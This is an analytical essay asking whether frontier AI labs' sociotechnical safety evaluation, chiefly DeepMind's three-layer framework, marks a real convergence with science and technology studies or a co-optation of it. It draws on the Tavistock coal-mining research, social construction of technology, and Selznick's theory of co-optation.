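# Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation at Frontier AI Laboratories: Convergence with Science Studies or Co-optation?

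## What "sociotechnical" means, and how to tell convergence from co-optation

Sociotechnical safety evaluation means testing an AI system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it, on the premise that nobody can judge its risks from the software alone. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, have adopted the term and some of the practice. In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative AI at three layers: the model's capabilities, its use by people, and its effects on society. The term "sociotechnical" was already well established in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies make and use science and technology and give them authority. Scholars there had argued for decades that technical tests miss much of what determines whether a technology works and whom it harms. On one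 reading, the laboratories have finally accepted this argument. On the other, they use the term without accepting the argument, and turn claims about context and institutions into things a company can measure without changing its decisions. The dispute is harder to settle because the term has two histories, one of which includes the kind of work for management that critics now distrust.

### The coal mines

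The older history begins in British coal mining in 1949. Output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, many men worked on one long face, each with a single task, and supervisors coordinated them.

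In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981), a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, recalls events from three decades earlier. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, had returned from a visit to his old colliery in Yorkshire with news of the Haighmoor seam. Better roof control had made shorter faces possible there, and the men, backed by their union, had proposed working them in largely self-managing groups that swapped jobs and shifts. Accidents and absences were rare and productivity was high, while the usual troubles continued elsewhere in the same pit.

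Trist concluded that engineers were wrong to let machinery dictate how people worked. He saw a workplace as a "socio-technical system" of people and equipment, in which both economic performance and workers' satisfaction depended on the "goodness of fit" between the two. The best evidence came later, from Durham, where groups of 40 to 50 men managed themselves on a longwall face. Output was 25 percent higher than on a conventionally organised face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. One pair of faces is weak evidence for a general law, but it is enough to refute the widespread belief in the industry that longwall machinery ruled out self-managing groups.

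In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research organisation Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf describe this research as a consulting job for a mine owner, one of the Institute's earliest clients, who wanted the gains that the new machines had promised. But in Trist's account, which they cite, the state had just nationalised the mines, public research funds paid for the project, and the researchers gained access to the coal face by agreement with local managers and the union. Still, a manager could endorse the project's aims. The researchers looked for changes in working practice that would raise productivity without much capital, and their programme included criteria for the best match between people and machines and ways to measure the outcome.

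Management welcomed the research only up to a point. The divisional coal board stopped the Haighmoor research and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper that Trist and Bamforth published in 1951. According to Trist, the board feared the "power change" that would follow if groups ran themselves. A second site, in the East Midlands, went back to conventional working within a year or two of a new chairman's arrival. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but had other priorities. According to the Wellcome Collection's archive record, *National Coal Board (NCB)*, the project lasted eight years "with interruptions". Trist had a stake in the work, and he also blamed the setbacks on unconscious envy of innovators. But the pattern recurred outside mining. When he asked a union leader in Ahmedabad why group working had not spread from one Indian textile company to the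 others, the leader said the other owners did not want to share the power.

The tradition that grew from these studies aimed to do more than raise output. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) describes humanistic principles that produced better working practices and joint agreements between workers and management in the 1960s and 1970s, then met a much harsher economic climate in the 1980s and 1990s. The principles depended on employers' willingness to apply them.

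### The bicycle

The second history comes from the sociology of science. In the 1970s, sociologists had begun to ask why scientists accept some claims and reject others, and they adopted a rule of symmetry, which was to explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. For example, X-rays exist and N-rays, a radiation that physicists reported in the early twentieth century, do not, but the rule forbids explaining belief in X-rays by nature and belief in N-rays by human folly. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed to study machines in the same way. Sociologists could then no longer explain a design's success by saying that it "worked", since people first had to settle what working meant. This approach is called constructivism. As Chen and Metcalf point out, it holds that practices such as peer review, working conditions and national funding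 priorities make innovation possible and set its bounds, not that engineers make knowledge up.

The standard example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the dominant machine was the Ordinary, which had a very high front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups to whom it mattered, including producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. A group counts as relevant when its members attach the same meaning to the object, so in sociological terms the Ordinary was several different machines, each with different faults. Some designers tried to accommodate young men's daredevil riding, while others tried to restrict the new freedom of travel that cycling gave women. Pinch and Bijker called this openness "interpretative flexibility" and the process that ends it "closure".

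The air-filled tyre, an episode summarised in university teaching notes titled *The Social Construction*, shows how closure can come about. Dunlop thought the tyre was the best cure for vibration, but few others liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not much mind vibration. It succeeded because it turned out to be faster, although Dunlop had set out to reduce vibration. An accurate test of vibration could therefore have missed why the tyre succeeded. Constructivists have the same worry about any evaluation whose designer has already decided what the technology is for. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, make the general point that an artefact leaves room for several designs, so whichever one emerges could have been different.

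Science studies has not always met its own standard either. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a critique that continues the bicycle story, objects that the approach studies a technology's development first and its wider social context in a separate, later stage. It also finds that the approach says too little about the "relevant social groups" that are supposed to explain that development.

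Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, gave the constructivist position a more political form, which she called co-production. She argues that societies produce their knowledge and their social order together, and that each depends on the other. If she is right, a measure of AI risk describes a danger and also helps to establish who has the standing to say what is dangerous and who has to act on it. Jasanoff later wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future around which nations organise policy. Chen and Metcalf apply this idea to the differing visions of AI in the United States, the European Union and China.

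### "Affects" and "inextricable"

Both traditions reject the study of machines alone, so a laboratory can use the word "sociotechnical" without saying which tradition it means. Spelling offers a hint, since management researchers tend to keep the hyphen and science studies scholars usually drop it. The abbreviation STS doesn't help, because it stands for both "socio-technical systems" and "science and technology studies". Chen and Metcalf, who complain that AI companies and policymakers use the term loosely, offer a better marker. In their account, the sociotechnical claim is that technology and society are "inextricable", so any explanation of how a system turns out must include both. They call it a truism to say only that each affects the other, which implies that the two are separate things that occasionally come into contact.

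Somebody who holds the weaker view can test a model and record its properties before studying how those properties affect people. On the stronger view, testing and recording already involve social decisions. An article in Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher* gives an example. Developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and this favours some people's perspectives at the expense of others'. The resulting preferences are a property of the model, but they also reflect whom the company asked.

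*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) discusses a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Several statistical measures of fairness conflict, so choosing among them requires knowing who is most vulnerable to a wrong accusation. Even with a well-chosen measure, two agencies using the same software could treat people very differently, because a fair outcome also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or sparing the innocent, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

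To describe such arrangements, Kudina and van de Poel adopt a scheme whose building blocks are technologies, human agents and institutions. For AI they add artificial agents that adapt to their surroundings without human direction, and technical rules that govern how those agents interact. The scheme gives an evaluator a useful list of things to look at, but "institutions" here means social rules, such as laws and habits, and expressly excludes organisations. A company therefore appears in the scheme only through its people and its rules, and an evaluator could fill in every heading for the welfare agency without asking anything about the firm that built the software.

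Holding a laboratory to inextricability should not require rejecting every bench test. Chen and Metcalf, who defend the strong claim, call technical analysis necessary and want sociotechnical analysis to complement it. In a footnote, they accept that scholars of science and technology studies would be correct to call a system sociotechnical even inside the laboratory, but they set this aside because regulators need to separate what happens before deployment from what happens after. If they can relax the strong claim for practical purposes, a company does not betray it merely by testing its model in isolation. Trist did not hold only the weak view, either. His talk of "fit" treats people and equipment as two factors to adjust to each other, but he also described a society's material and symbolic cultures as "co-producers of each other". The two traditions differ most clearly over what research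 is for. The Tavistock researchers wanted to make the system perform better for everyone in it, while constructivists ask who decided what "better" means.

### Absorbing a critic

Scholars of organisations take the term co-optation from the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor farming region of the American South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition of co-optation as taking new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick distinguished two forms. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives up some power to a group strong enough to demand it, and tends to keep quiet about the arrangement. The Authority did this with the region's agricultural colleges, which gained real influence over its farm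 policy. In formal co-optation, the organisation publicly gives people seats, titles and responsibilities but keeps making the decisions itself, and Selznick's example was local citizens' committees.

A later essay on Selznick, *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), stresses the second form, in which leaders invite others to share power and cooperate while trying to preserve the power they already hold. The invitation itself signals legitimacy. This is the sense that matters for judging an AI laboratory, but it has to cover adopting critics' language as well as bringing in the critics themselves. Co-optation then means doing either without changing the decisions and powers that were criticised. Convergence means adopting ideas from science studies in a way that changes what the laboratory examines, who judges and what it does.

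Neither definition requires a motive. Selznick had studied under Robert Merton, who drew sociologists' attention to the unintended effects of social action, and Betz shows that Selznick looked for functions that an organisation's members do not acknowledge. A researcher may join a company in good faith, do honest work and still lend it legitimacy that its decisions do not justify. The researcher's sincerity, which defenders of such work often cite, is therefore weak evidence against co-optation.

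A third possibility is that groups go on disagreeing but work together anyway. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, was an amateur naturalist. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data on evolution and the environment, but he depended on amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators who had concerns of their own. They worked together without reaching a consensus because they shared "boundary objects", such as a species, a habitat or the map of California. These were loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Grinnell's strict rules for collecting and describing specimens also helped the groups work together.

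"Sociotechnical" might be a boundary object, letting engineers and sociologists share a project while meaning different things by the word. But vagueness alone does not make a term a boundary object. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that readers had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the working arrangements that a boundary object serves, as well as the movement between its loose common use and its precise local ones. By that standard, a shared catalogue of evaluations is a better candidate than an adjective. Star and Griesemer also contrast two patterns of cooperation. In one, a single party reinterprets everyone else's concerns to suit its own goals, and all work must go through it. In the other, several parties control points that work must go through, and they have to negotiate. A laboratory that alone controls access to its models and usage records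 is well placed to impose the first pattern, even if its collaborations are friendly.

### Four tests

These sources suggest four provisional questions to ask about any piece of work, though none of the writers above proposed them as a set.

1. Is context part of the explanation, or does it arrive afterwards? It counts for convergence if evaluators explain a result by the model, its users and the surrounding rules acting together, and would change the test for a different setting. It counts for co-optation if the model receives its score in isolation and a remark about the importance of context follows. Adding human participants does not settle the matter, since a study can use people merely as instruments for measuring the model.

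2. Does the evaluation examine the developer itself? The rule of symmetry applies here: a company's conclusion that its model is safe needs explaining as much as a conclusion that it is dangerous. Work that looks into the company's training choices, deadlines, incentives and release procedures points to convergence. Where users and society are under study and the company appears only as the observer, the answer points the other way. Confidentiality may account for some of the silence, but a claim that outsiders cannot check earns no credit for convergence.

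3. Who chooses the harms, the measures and the thresholds? As with the bicycle, different groups will find different faults. Convergence would mean that affected people or independent researchers can add a harm, reject a measure or set the level at which a result becomes unacceptable, and that the company cannot simply overrule them. If it consults them, thanks them and decides alone, that is Selznick's formal co-optation. An arrangement in which each party keeps its own measures and shares only a common record would be a boundary object.

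4. Do the results change decisions? A finding that delays a release, alters a product or moves authority to someone else, at a cost the company would have preferred to avoid, is the best evidence of convergence. Findings that the company publishes, accepts and leaves without effect suggest co-optation. This is the hardest test to apply from outside. A company may change a product for commercial reasons and credit the research, or act on the research and never mention it.

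A single case can show signs of both convergence and co-optation. The Durham mining study made the organisation of work central to its explanation, and the Coal Board accepted its results but did not act on them. The agricultural colleges did change the Tennessee Valley Authority's policy, through an arrangement that the public could not see or contest.

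## Google DeepMind's three-layer evaluation framework of 2023

DeepMind's framework is a procedure for testing generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) thought that developers were drawing conclusions about safety that their tests of models and components could not support. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, they argue that whether an output harms anyone also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what surroundings. They took this point from system safety, the branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions across a whole system.

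### From a risk to a measurement

The framework defines evaluation as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact, and safety evaluation as the part that deals with possible or actual harm. Some evaluation is exploratory. A tester probes a model without a fixed question, or watches what people try to do with it, and may find a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

A directed evaluation has four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, such as gender bias, and turns it into something observable, such as how often an image generator draws a woman when the prompt is "nurse". The evaluator then measures it and judges the result against a normative baseline, a standard for what counts as "good", "fair" or "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues stress that every step involves value judgements.

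Many tests fail at operationalisation, the step that makes the target observable. One benchmark for harmful stereotypes measured how strongly language models associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could appear prejudiced for knowing that Norway exports salmon. A measure can also be accurate for only part of a harm, or produce results that don't hold outside the test. The researchers recommend basing each measure on published research or expert advice, recording what it leaves out, and comparing it with other measures of the same thing.

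*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed companion to the 2023 framework paper, defines safety as the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm, and notes that AI researchers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Both papers sort harms into the same six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental damage. The evaluator is supposed to assess a given harm at three layers, with different measures at each.

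### The three layers

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. Here "capability" includes the training data, the filters, the energy a model uses to answer a question, and the way a company combines its raters' opinions, as well as what the model can do. Evaluators can ask people to judge outputs against a set of rules (human annotation), run the model through a fixed set of tasks (benchmarking), or try to provoke it into harmful output (adversarial testing, or red teaming). With these methods they can detect stereotypes, factual errors, dangerous knowledge, and a drop in quality when the prompt is not in English.

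Each method has weaknesses. Annotators rarely resemble the wider population. Benchmark answers may be in the training data, and two benchmarks meant to measure the same quality can give conflicting results. Red-teamers find only what they think to try, and new kinds of failure typically appear after release. The main limitation, which better tests would not remove, is that a capability score is a proxy for harm. The harm happens to people outside the test, and its likelihood depends on circumstances that the test leaves out.

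At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies people who use the system or come across its output, including annotators, whose job may expose them to abusive or violent material. Behavioural experiments isolate general mechanisms, such as people's readiness to believe false claims that suit their views. User research examines a particular product through interviews, surveys and sessions in which people talk aloud as they use it. In passive monitoring, researchers follow what people do on a live service. For example, some researchers studied Go players who had practised with an AI teacher and found that the practice affected their skill and style of play afterwards.

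These methods can detect overreliance, misplaced trust, and products that work well for some groups and badly for others. Weidinger and colleagues insist on real participants because they consider simulated ones too untried to support serious decisions. But laboratory experiments are often contrived, their participants are often white, educated people from rich countries, and small samples miss small effects. Findings about one product often do not carry over to another, and monitoring alone rarely establishes causes. Studies of individual users also reveal little about effects at scale. For example, a million writers might each benefit from the same assistant while published writing as a whole became more uniform.

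The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy, institutions and the natural environment. The system can be as small as a hospital. Researchers can observe a pilot project from inside an institution. Ethnographers did this with an earlier type of AI in a police force and found that it amplified unfair discrimination. Researchers can also assess impacts before or after a wide release, or forecast them, for instance by comparing what a model can do with the tasks that make up a job.

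Evaluation at this layer is slow and uncertain. Results from a pilot in one hospital may not hold in another, and wide adoption can cancel an effect that appeared in a small trial. Forecasters can estimate which jobs AI will affect, but need further assumptions to predict whether it will make workers more productive or replace them. Assessments after release use real outcomes but come too late to prevent the harm they find, which is one reason evidence from this layer cannot replace tests of the model.

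### Misinformation, layer by layer

Weidinger and colleagues work through one harm, misinformation, in an appendix. No single test can measure it, so they connect it to metrics through narrower concepts.

The framework's discussion of the capability layer begins with factuality. Automated tools compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or check whether a reliable source supports each one. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions, measures how likely a model is to repeat falsehoods learned by imitating human writing. Human raters can check claims with a search engine. But some of these checks don't account for how trustworthy the source is, and they go out of date quickly on subjects such as Covid-19, where the accepted facts kept changing.

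Factuality is also a poor guide to whether content will mislead people. A video of a cat scuba diving is false, but few people would believe it, while a genuine photograph with a false caption can deceive many. The researchers therefore propose measuring credibility as well. Automatic scores of how closely generated images resemble real ones give a rough indication, although critics have found that these scores correspond poorly to human perceptions of quality. The researchers also propose measuring societal relevance, since a fake video of police brutality could do more damage shortly before an election. They admit that this is hard to turn into a metric, and suggest that journalists and professional fact-checkers could draw up the criteria.

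At the human interaction layer, evaluators test whether the output deceives people. They can ask participants to tell synthetic items from human-made ones and to identify which items are false. According to the appendix, several studies of this type found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. Evaluators can also test whether synthetic propaganda changes people's political attitudes. They also need to check whether people stop believing things that are true. There is evidence that putting a warning label on some fake items makes unlabelled items seem more accurate, so even a correct label could mislead people about the items without one.

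Effects on society depend on factors such as norms for sharing news and whether there are institutions that check facts. Evaluators can forecast these effects beforehand but can measure them only after many people have used the system for some time. They could track public trust in the media across a whole population, as researchers have done for social media, or estimate how much synthetic content people encounter. For the estimate, Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending the method of an earlier study of fake news in the United States, which used nationally representative samples of what people consumed on phones, computers and television. They also cite a comparison of activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system. It concerned damage to a public store of human knowledge, which they count as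 part of the same harm.

The appendix lists measures but doesn't apply all three layers to any one system, and it sets no limit for acceptable misinformation. Two years later, the lead author returned to the misinformation example with academics and researchers from Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reduces the example to three questions. Evaluators can judge accuracy from a model's output, but they need studies of people to learn whether anyone believes it and studies of the wider system to learn how it spreads. Weidinger and colleagues argue that comparing the answers gives a fuller picture than any one measure.

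### How the layers fit together

The layers "progressively add" context, first the user and then the society around the user and model. The layers are not ranked, and work on all three can go on at once and begin before release. For example, one team can examine the training data while another studies how people come to trust machines and a third looks at the economic effects of an earlier, comparable technology.

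The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Red teaming normally belongs to the capability layer, but if researchers focus on how hard it was for the tester to get harmful output, they are studying human interaction. Findings at one layer can also give early warning of problems at another. For example, if a product works less well for one group of users, that group may later fare worse in society.

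Effects also run inward, as when annotators' opinions shape a model through its training. Evaluators can use similar feedback loops. In the 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues imagine a coding model that passes its benchmarks because its programs run. Monitoring after release then shows that users often misunderstand the programs and apply them wrongly. The evaluators could respond by adding a test of code readability for future models before release.

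Deciding when to evaluate a model involves a compromise known as Collingridge's dilemma, because a technology is easiest to change early in its life, when people know least about its effects. The dilemma is less severe for software, which is easier to change after release than most products, but it still applies. The 2023 paper therefore calls for evaluation at several points, from the planning of a model to its use by the public.

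### Who evaluates what

Weidinger and colleagues assign primary responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. Model developers take the capability layer because they know most about the system and have most control over it. Application developers, who build products on models, take the human interaction layer. Systemic impact falls mainly to governments and other third parties, such as civic groups and organisations that represent users. These groups may know a field like public health or finance better than an AI company does, and governments also have a duty to protect the public over the long term.

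DeepMind's public summary, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), shows each party's share of responsibility as a curve that rises and falls across the layers, and states that no layer is entirely one actor's responsibility. The full paper gives good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities as well. It also notes that application developers may hold private records of how people use their products, which puts them in a key position to study systemic impact. An outside body mainly responsible for that layer could therefore depend on a company for some of its data.

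One company often fills the first two roles. A company that both builds a model and puts it into products, as Google does with Gemini, may be responsible for evaluating both capability and human interaction. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) report that DeepMind's tests of the Gemini models concentrated on early indicators of harm, such as the model's outputs, and refer to the 2023 proposal to distribute evaluation among different actors. They add that product teams carried out further tests and monitoring downstream.

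### Four conditions, and two obstacles

According to the 2023 paper, evaluation makes a difference only under four conditions. Tests for the relevant harms have to exist, and the paper's survey of published evaluations found many gaps. Developers have to run the tests regularly, starting when they plan a model. The results must have consequences. And evaluation has to become more standardised and more independent of the developers.

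The researchers say evaluation results should reach decision-makers in time to affect the decision. The teams that produce the results should be separate from the developers, with enough staff and computing power and with incentives to be accurate. The researchers also say a company needs procedures for delaying or stopping a release, or for suspending a system already in use.

Weidinger and colleagues later looked to older industries for lessons on independence. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which could run long experiments that scattered researchers could not, and the US road safety agency, whose monitoring led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres.

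Regular testing can make a measure less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Strathern (1997) gave the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a commentary on the spread of audit in British universities. If AI developers check a model against the same list of insults every week, they will get rid of those insults, and the score will improve more than the model's behaviour does.

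The proposed remedy is to keep two sets of tests. Developers use one to improve the model, and evaluators keep the other secret and use it to judge whether the model is safe. Weidinger and colleagues (2024) call these "development" and "assurance" evaluations. For Gemini, Google staff ran the assurance tests before the decision on release, using prompts that the development team could not see. Outside organisations tested the model separately.

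A further obstacle is the "realism trade-off", which the DeepMind researchers take from *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University. Liao and Xiao weigh the realism of a test against the resources it requires. Field studies in a community or workplace are the most realistic. Controlled experiments are less so, because researchers intrude on the situation, and surveys take people's answers out of context. To show how researchers can use fewer resources, Liao and Xiao describe a scheme from work on explaining AI decisions. The most demanding option is to have people do real tasks with the actual application. A less demanding one gives people simplified tasks, and the least demanding replaces people with a formal metric. Liao and Xiao accept less demanding tests as long as evaluators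 say what each one stands in for and what it misses.

In DeepMind's version, one end of the spectrum is long-term ethnography of a particular place, which is highly accurate, and the other is automated benchmarks, which are "automated and highly generalisable". Here "generalisable" presumably means that one benchmark can serve for many models, since the same paper warns that benchmark results often fail to generalise to new situations. Automated testing is not always cheap. The 2025 paper reports that a single run of HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. To deal with the trade-off, the researchers propose mixing methods, with quick tests to guide development and slower, more realistic studies to inform important decisions.

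### Ethics and extreme risks

Two research communities had been studying the harms of AI largely apart from each other. "AI ethics" researchers work mostly on present harms such as discrimination, and "AI safety" researchers on loss of control and catastrophe. Some ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Safety researchers often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on.

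Weidinger and colleagues hoped that their framework could help coordinate the two. They argued that advances in generative AI were "forcing a collapse of these epistemological silos", because both kinds of risk now arose from similar technology and on similar timescales. The same procedure can accommodate both. For example, an evaluator could test whether a model produces dangerous biological information, then study whether people using the model as a laboratory assistant might accidentally follow hazardous instructions, and finally model how a new pathogen could spread.

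By April 2024 DeepMind was describing this as an achievement. Its report on Gemini states that "uniting these communities" had made a holistic approach possible, since tests for child safety, bias and bioweapons share methods, infrastructure and institutional design. The company still had one council for ethics and safety reviews and another for extreme risks.

Outside the company, safety and ethics research remained largely separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study sorted papers by keyword and left out preprints, which matter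 a great deal in AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), one of whom lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers from the two fields, had a language model classify the 3,536 whose full text they could obtain, and found that 95.4 percent did not engage with the other side. That figure probably exaggerates the hostility, since a narrow technical paper may have no reason to mention another field. Papers from both fields also raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But only 59 papers confronted the disagreements and tried to develop a joint approach. Another 72 acknowledged the other field without really engaging with it, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that such coexistence lets people invoke the other community's concerns as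 cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

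## Comparing the framework with constructivist theory

DeepMind's framework aims partly to bring AI ethics and AI safety researchers together. It also draws on science studies, and readers can check how in the text, because Weidinger and colleagues cite constructivist scholars where they define their terms and where they admit the limits of testing. The text shows which constructivist ideas they adopted and which they left out, but not whether DeepMind acts on these ideas.

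### Values, categories and thresholds

Under the heading "Evaluation is never value-neutral", Weidinger and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that every evaluation expresses the values of the people who conduct it. They cite a book on classification by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, the sociologist who had earlier written about boundary objects. Someone has to decide which harms to test for, what counts as good performance, and for whom the system should work well.

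Such decisions also persist in later evaluations. The Winogender and WinoBias benchmarks originally tested how models work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias in language models because they link gender with occupation. Researchers then used gender and occupation to measure bias in image generators too.

Weidinger and colleagues are equally cautious about sorting people into groups. Assigning people a fixed ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender identity may make fluid or disputed categories more rigid. Treating race as a fixed attribute can misrepresent whom a system harms, partly because race interacts with social class. Collecting such information can also endanger people or invade their privacy. The usual remedy for a biased test is to include the groups it left out, but they point out that some communities may not want this, because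 taking part takes time and can expose them to surveillance.

A score can't be used to judge whether a system is safe until someone decides what level is acceptable. According to the paper, this threshold is legitimate only if an adequate institution or process sets it, such as an expert group, a democratic body or "fair and inclusive deliberation processes" centred on the people affected. The threshold may also depend on the use, since a rate of factual error that is tolerable in a creative writing tool might be unacceptable in one that delivers news.

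On all three points the researchers accept a constructivist argument, and anyone who shared their view would stop treating a benchmark score as a neutral fact. But they make the argument while discussing the limits of evaluation, and it adds no step to the procedure. The procedure makes nobody responsible for convening the people affected, and a company could meet the condition on thresholds by appointing a panel of experts. The researchers say participation should "ideally" happen, but the first step is only to document the choices. Developers will usually run the capability tests, and often the user studies, so both will mostly reflect the company's values.

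### Working "as intended"

Weidinger and colleagues call AI systems sociotechnical because the technology needs both people and machines to "work as intended". The wording closely follows a sentence in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a critique of attempts to build fairness into algorithms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote that paper, is among the people the DeepMind team thank for feedback and contributions.

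Used as a definition, the sentence leaves open whose intention counts. Dunlop meant his tyre to reduce vibration, and cyclists adopted it for speed. Selbst and colleagues address this problem later in their paper, drawing on Pinch and Bijker to point out that designers exercise power when they choose which groups to listen to. DeepMind's researchers took the sentence without that discussion, so their definition gives an evaluator no reason to look for harm in a product that does what its maker intended.

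Other passages in the paper come closer to the constructivist view. Weidinger and colleagues write that AI systems and societies shape each other, and they tell evaluators to study actual use because it often differs from intended use.

Describing the layers as adding context raises a similar problem, because it suggests that the technical object is finished before society has any influence on it. Selbst and colleagues quote the sociologist John Law's warning against "adding the social as an explanatory afterthought". The framework partly avoids this problem, because DeepMind's researchers describe the layers as a "guiding structure" and their capability layer already covers how a company combines its raters' opinions. An evaluator could therefore explain a model's answers by whose opinions the company collected. The framework allows this explanation but doesn't call for it. The researchers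 advise evaluators to disclose the raters' demographics as a clue to bias in the data, but don't address why the company recruited those people.

Chen and Metcalf concede that regulators need to separate questions before deployment from questions after it, which gives DeepMind a further defence. But that does not justify leaving out a developer's hiring, deadlines and revenue targets, which, like the model, exist before deployment.

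### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that researchers can fall into even when they try to account for social context. Their main example is software that scores a defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing another crime. They were writing about fairness algorithms, so applying the traps to an evaluation framework takes some interpretation.

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that determines whether an outcome is fair. A risk tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain percentage if courts use its thresholds. But judges follow its advice only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for their actual decisions to release or jail defendants. The proposed remedy, which Law called "heterogeneous engineering", is to treat people and institutions as parts of the design. A mobile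 phone, for instance, depends on network companies, regulators and standards bodies as well as batteries and satellites.

Selbst and colleagues expect better results from any boundary that contains at least one technical and one social element, and they accept leaving things out to keep the problem tractable. By this standard, a laboratory shouldn't be faulted merely for wanting tests it can finish, and DeepMind's studies of users meet the minimum. But Selbst and colleagues also list incentives and decision-making cultures among the things that belong inside the boundary. The framework covers these much more in the hospital or police force that adopts an AI system than in the company that supplies it. Some exceptions appear in its catalogue of harms, which includes training a model on artists' work without consent and exploiting the workers who label data.

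The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Computer scientists are especially prone to it because they prize code that others can reuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that were unsuccessful in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for power. Akrich called the behaviour that designers expect of users a "script".

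DeepMind's researchers show that tests, too, are reused in settings they weren't designed for. Developers adapted one test of sentiment bias for GPT-3, expanded its prompts for DeepMind's Gopher, and then drew on those prompts to measure toxicity in several languages for Google's PaLM 2. The paper cites Selbst and colleagues on the danger of such reuse and tells evaluators to check where a test came from and what norms it reflects. Yet it also calls for standardised tests, which make models easier to compare but are harder to adapt to a particular place. General-purpose models are even harder to test in context because they have no settled use. Evaluators are supposed to imagine likely applications and map the "critical user journeys" through them. These journeys are scripts in Akrich's sense, and the paper rightly requires monitoring of real use as well.

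American employment law illustrates the formalism trap, in which a formula replaces a concept that people settle by procedure and argument. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while an employer who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical. Regulators use an "80 percent rule" to spot discriminatory selection, but the employer can then argue that the selection test is necessary for the job, and the worker can point to an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Some computer scientists turned the 80 percent rule into a mathematical measure of bias and left out these arguments.

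Weidinger and colleagues avoid the crudest version of this mistake, because they call the choice of measure contestable and accept qualitative evidence. But they also treat harm as a "latent construct", something that can only be measured indirectly. On this view, when two measures give different results, the problem is one of validity, which better research can reduce. But research cannot settle a disagreement between groups about what the harm is. Selbst and colleagues also warn of closure by redefinition, in which engineers replace a problem with one they can solve and then treat the original as solved. If enough people accept a developer's tests, "safe" could come to mean that a model has passed them.

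The framework is best at avoiding the ripple effect trap, which is to ignore how a technology changes the setting it enters. DeepMind's systemic impact layer is meant to find such changes. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results. Risk scores may similarly lead judges to care more about keeping dangerous people locked up than about rehabilitation, because the scores measure only danger.

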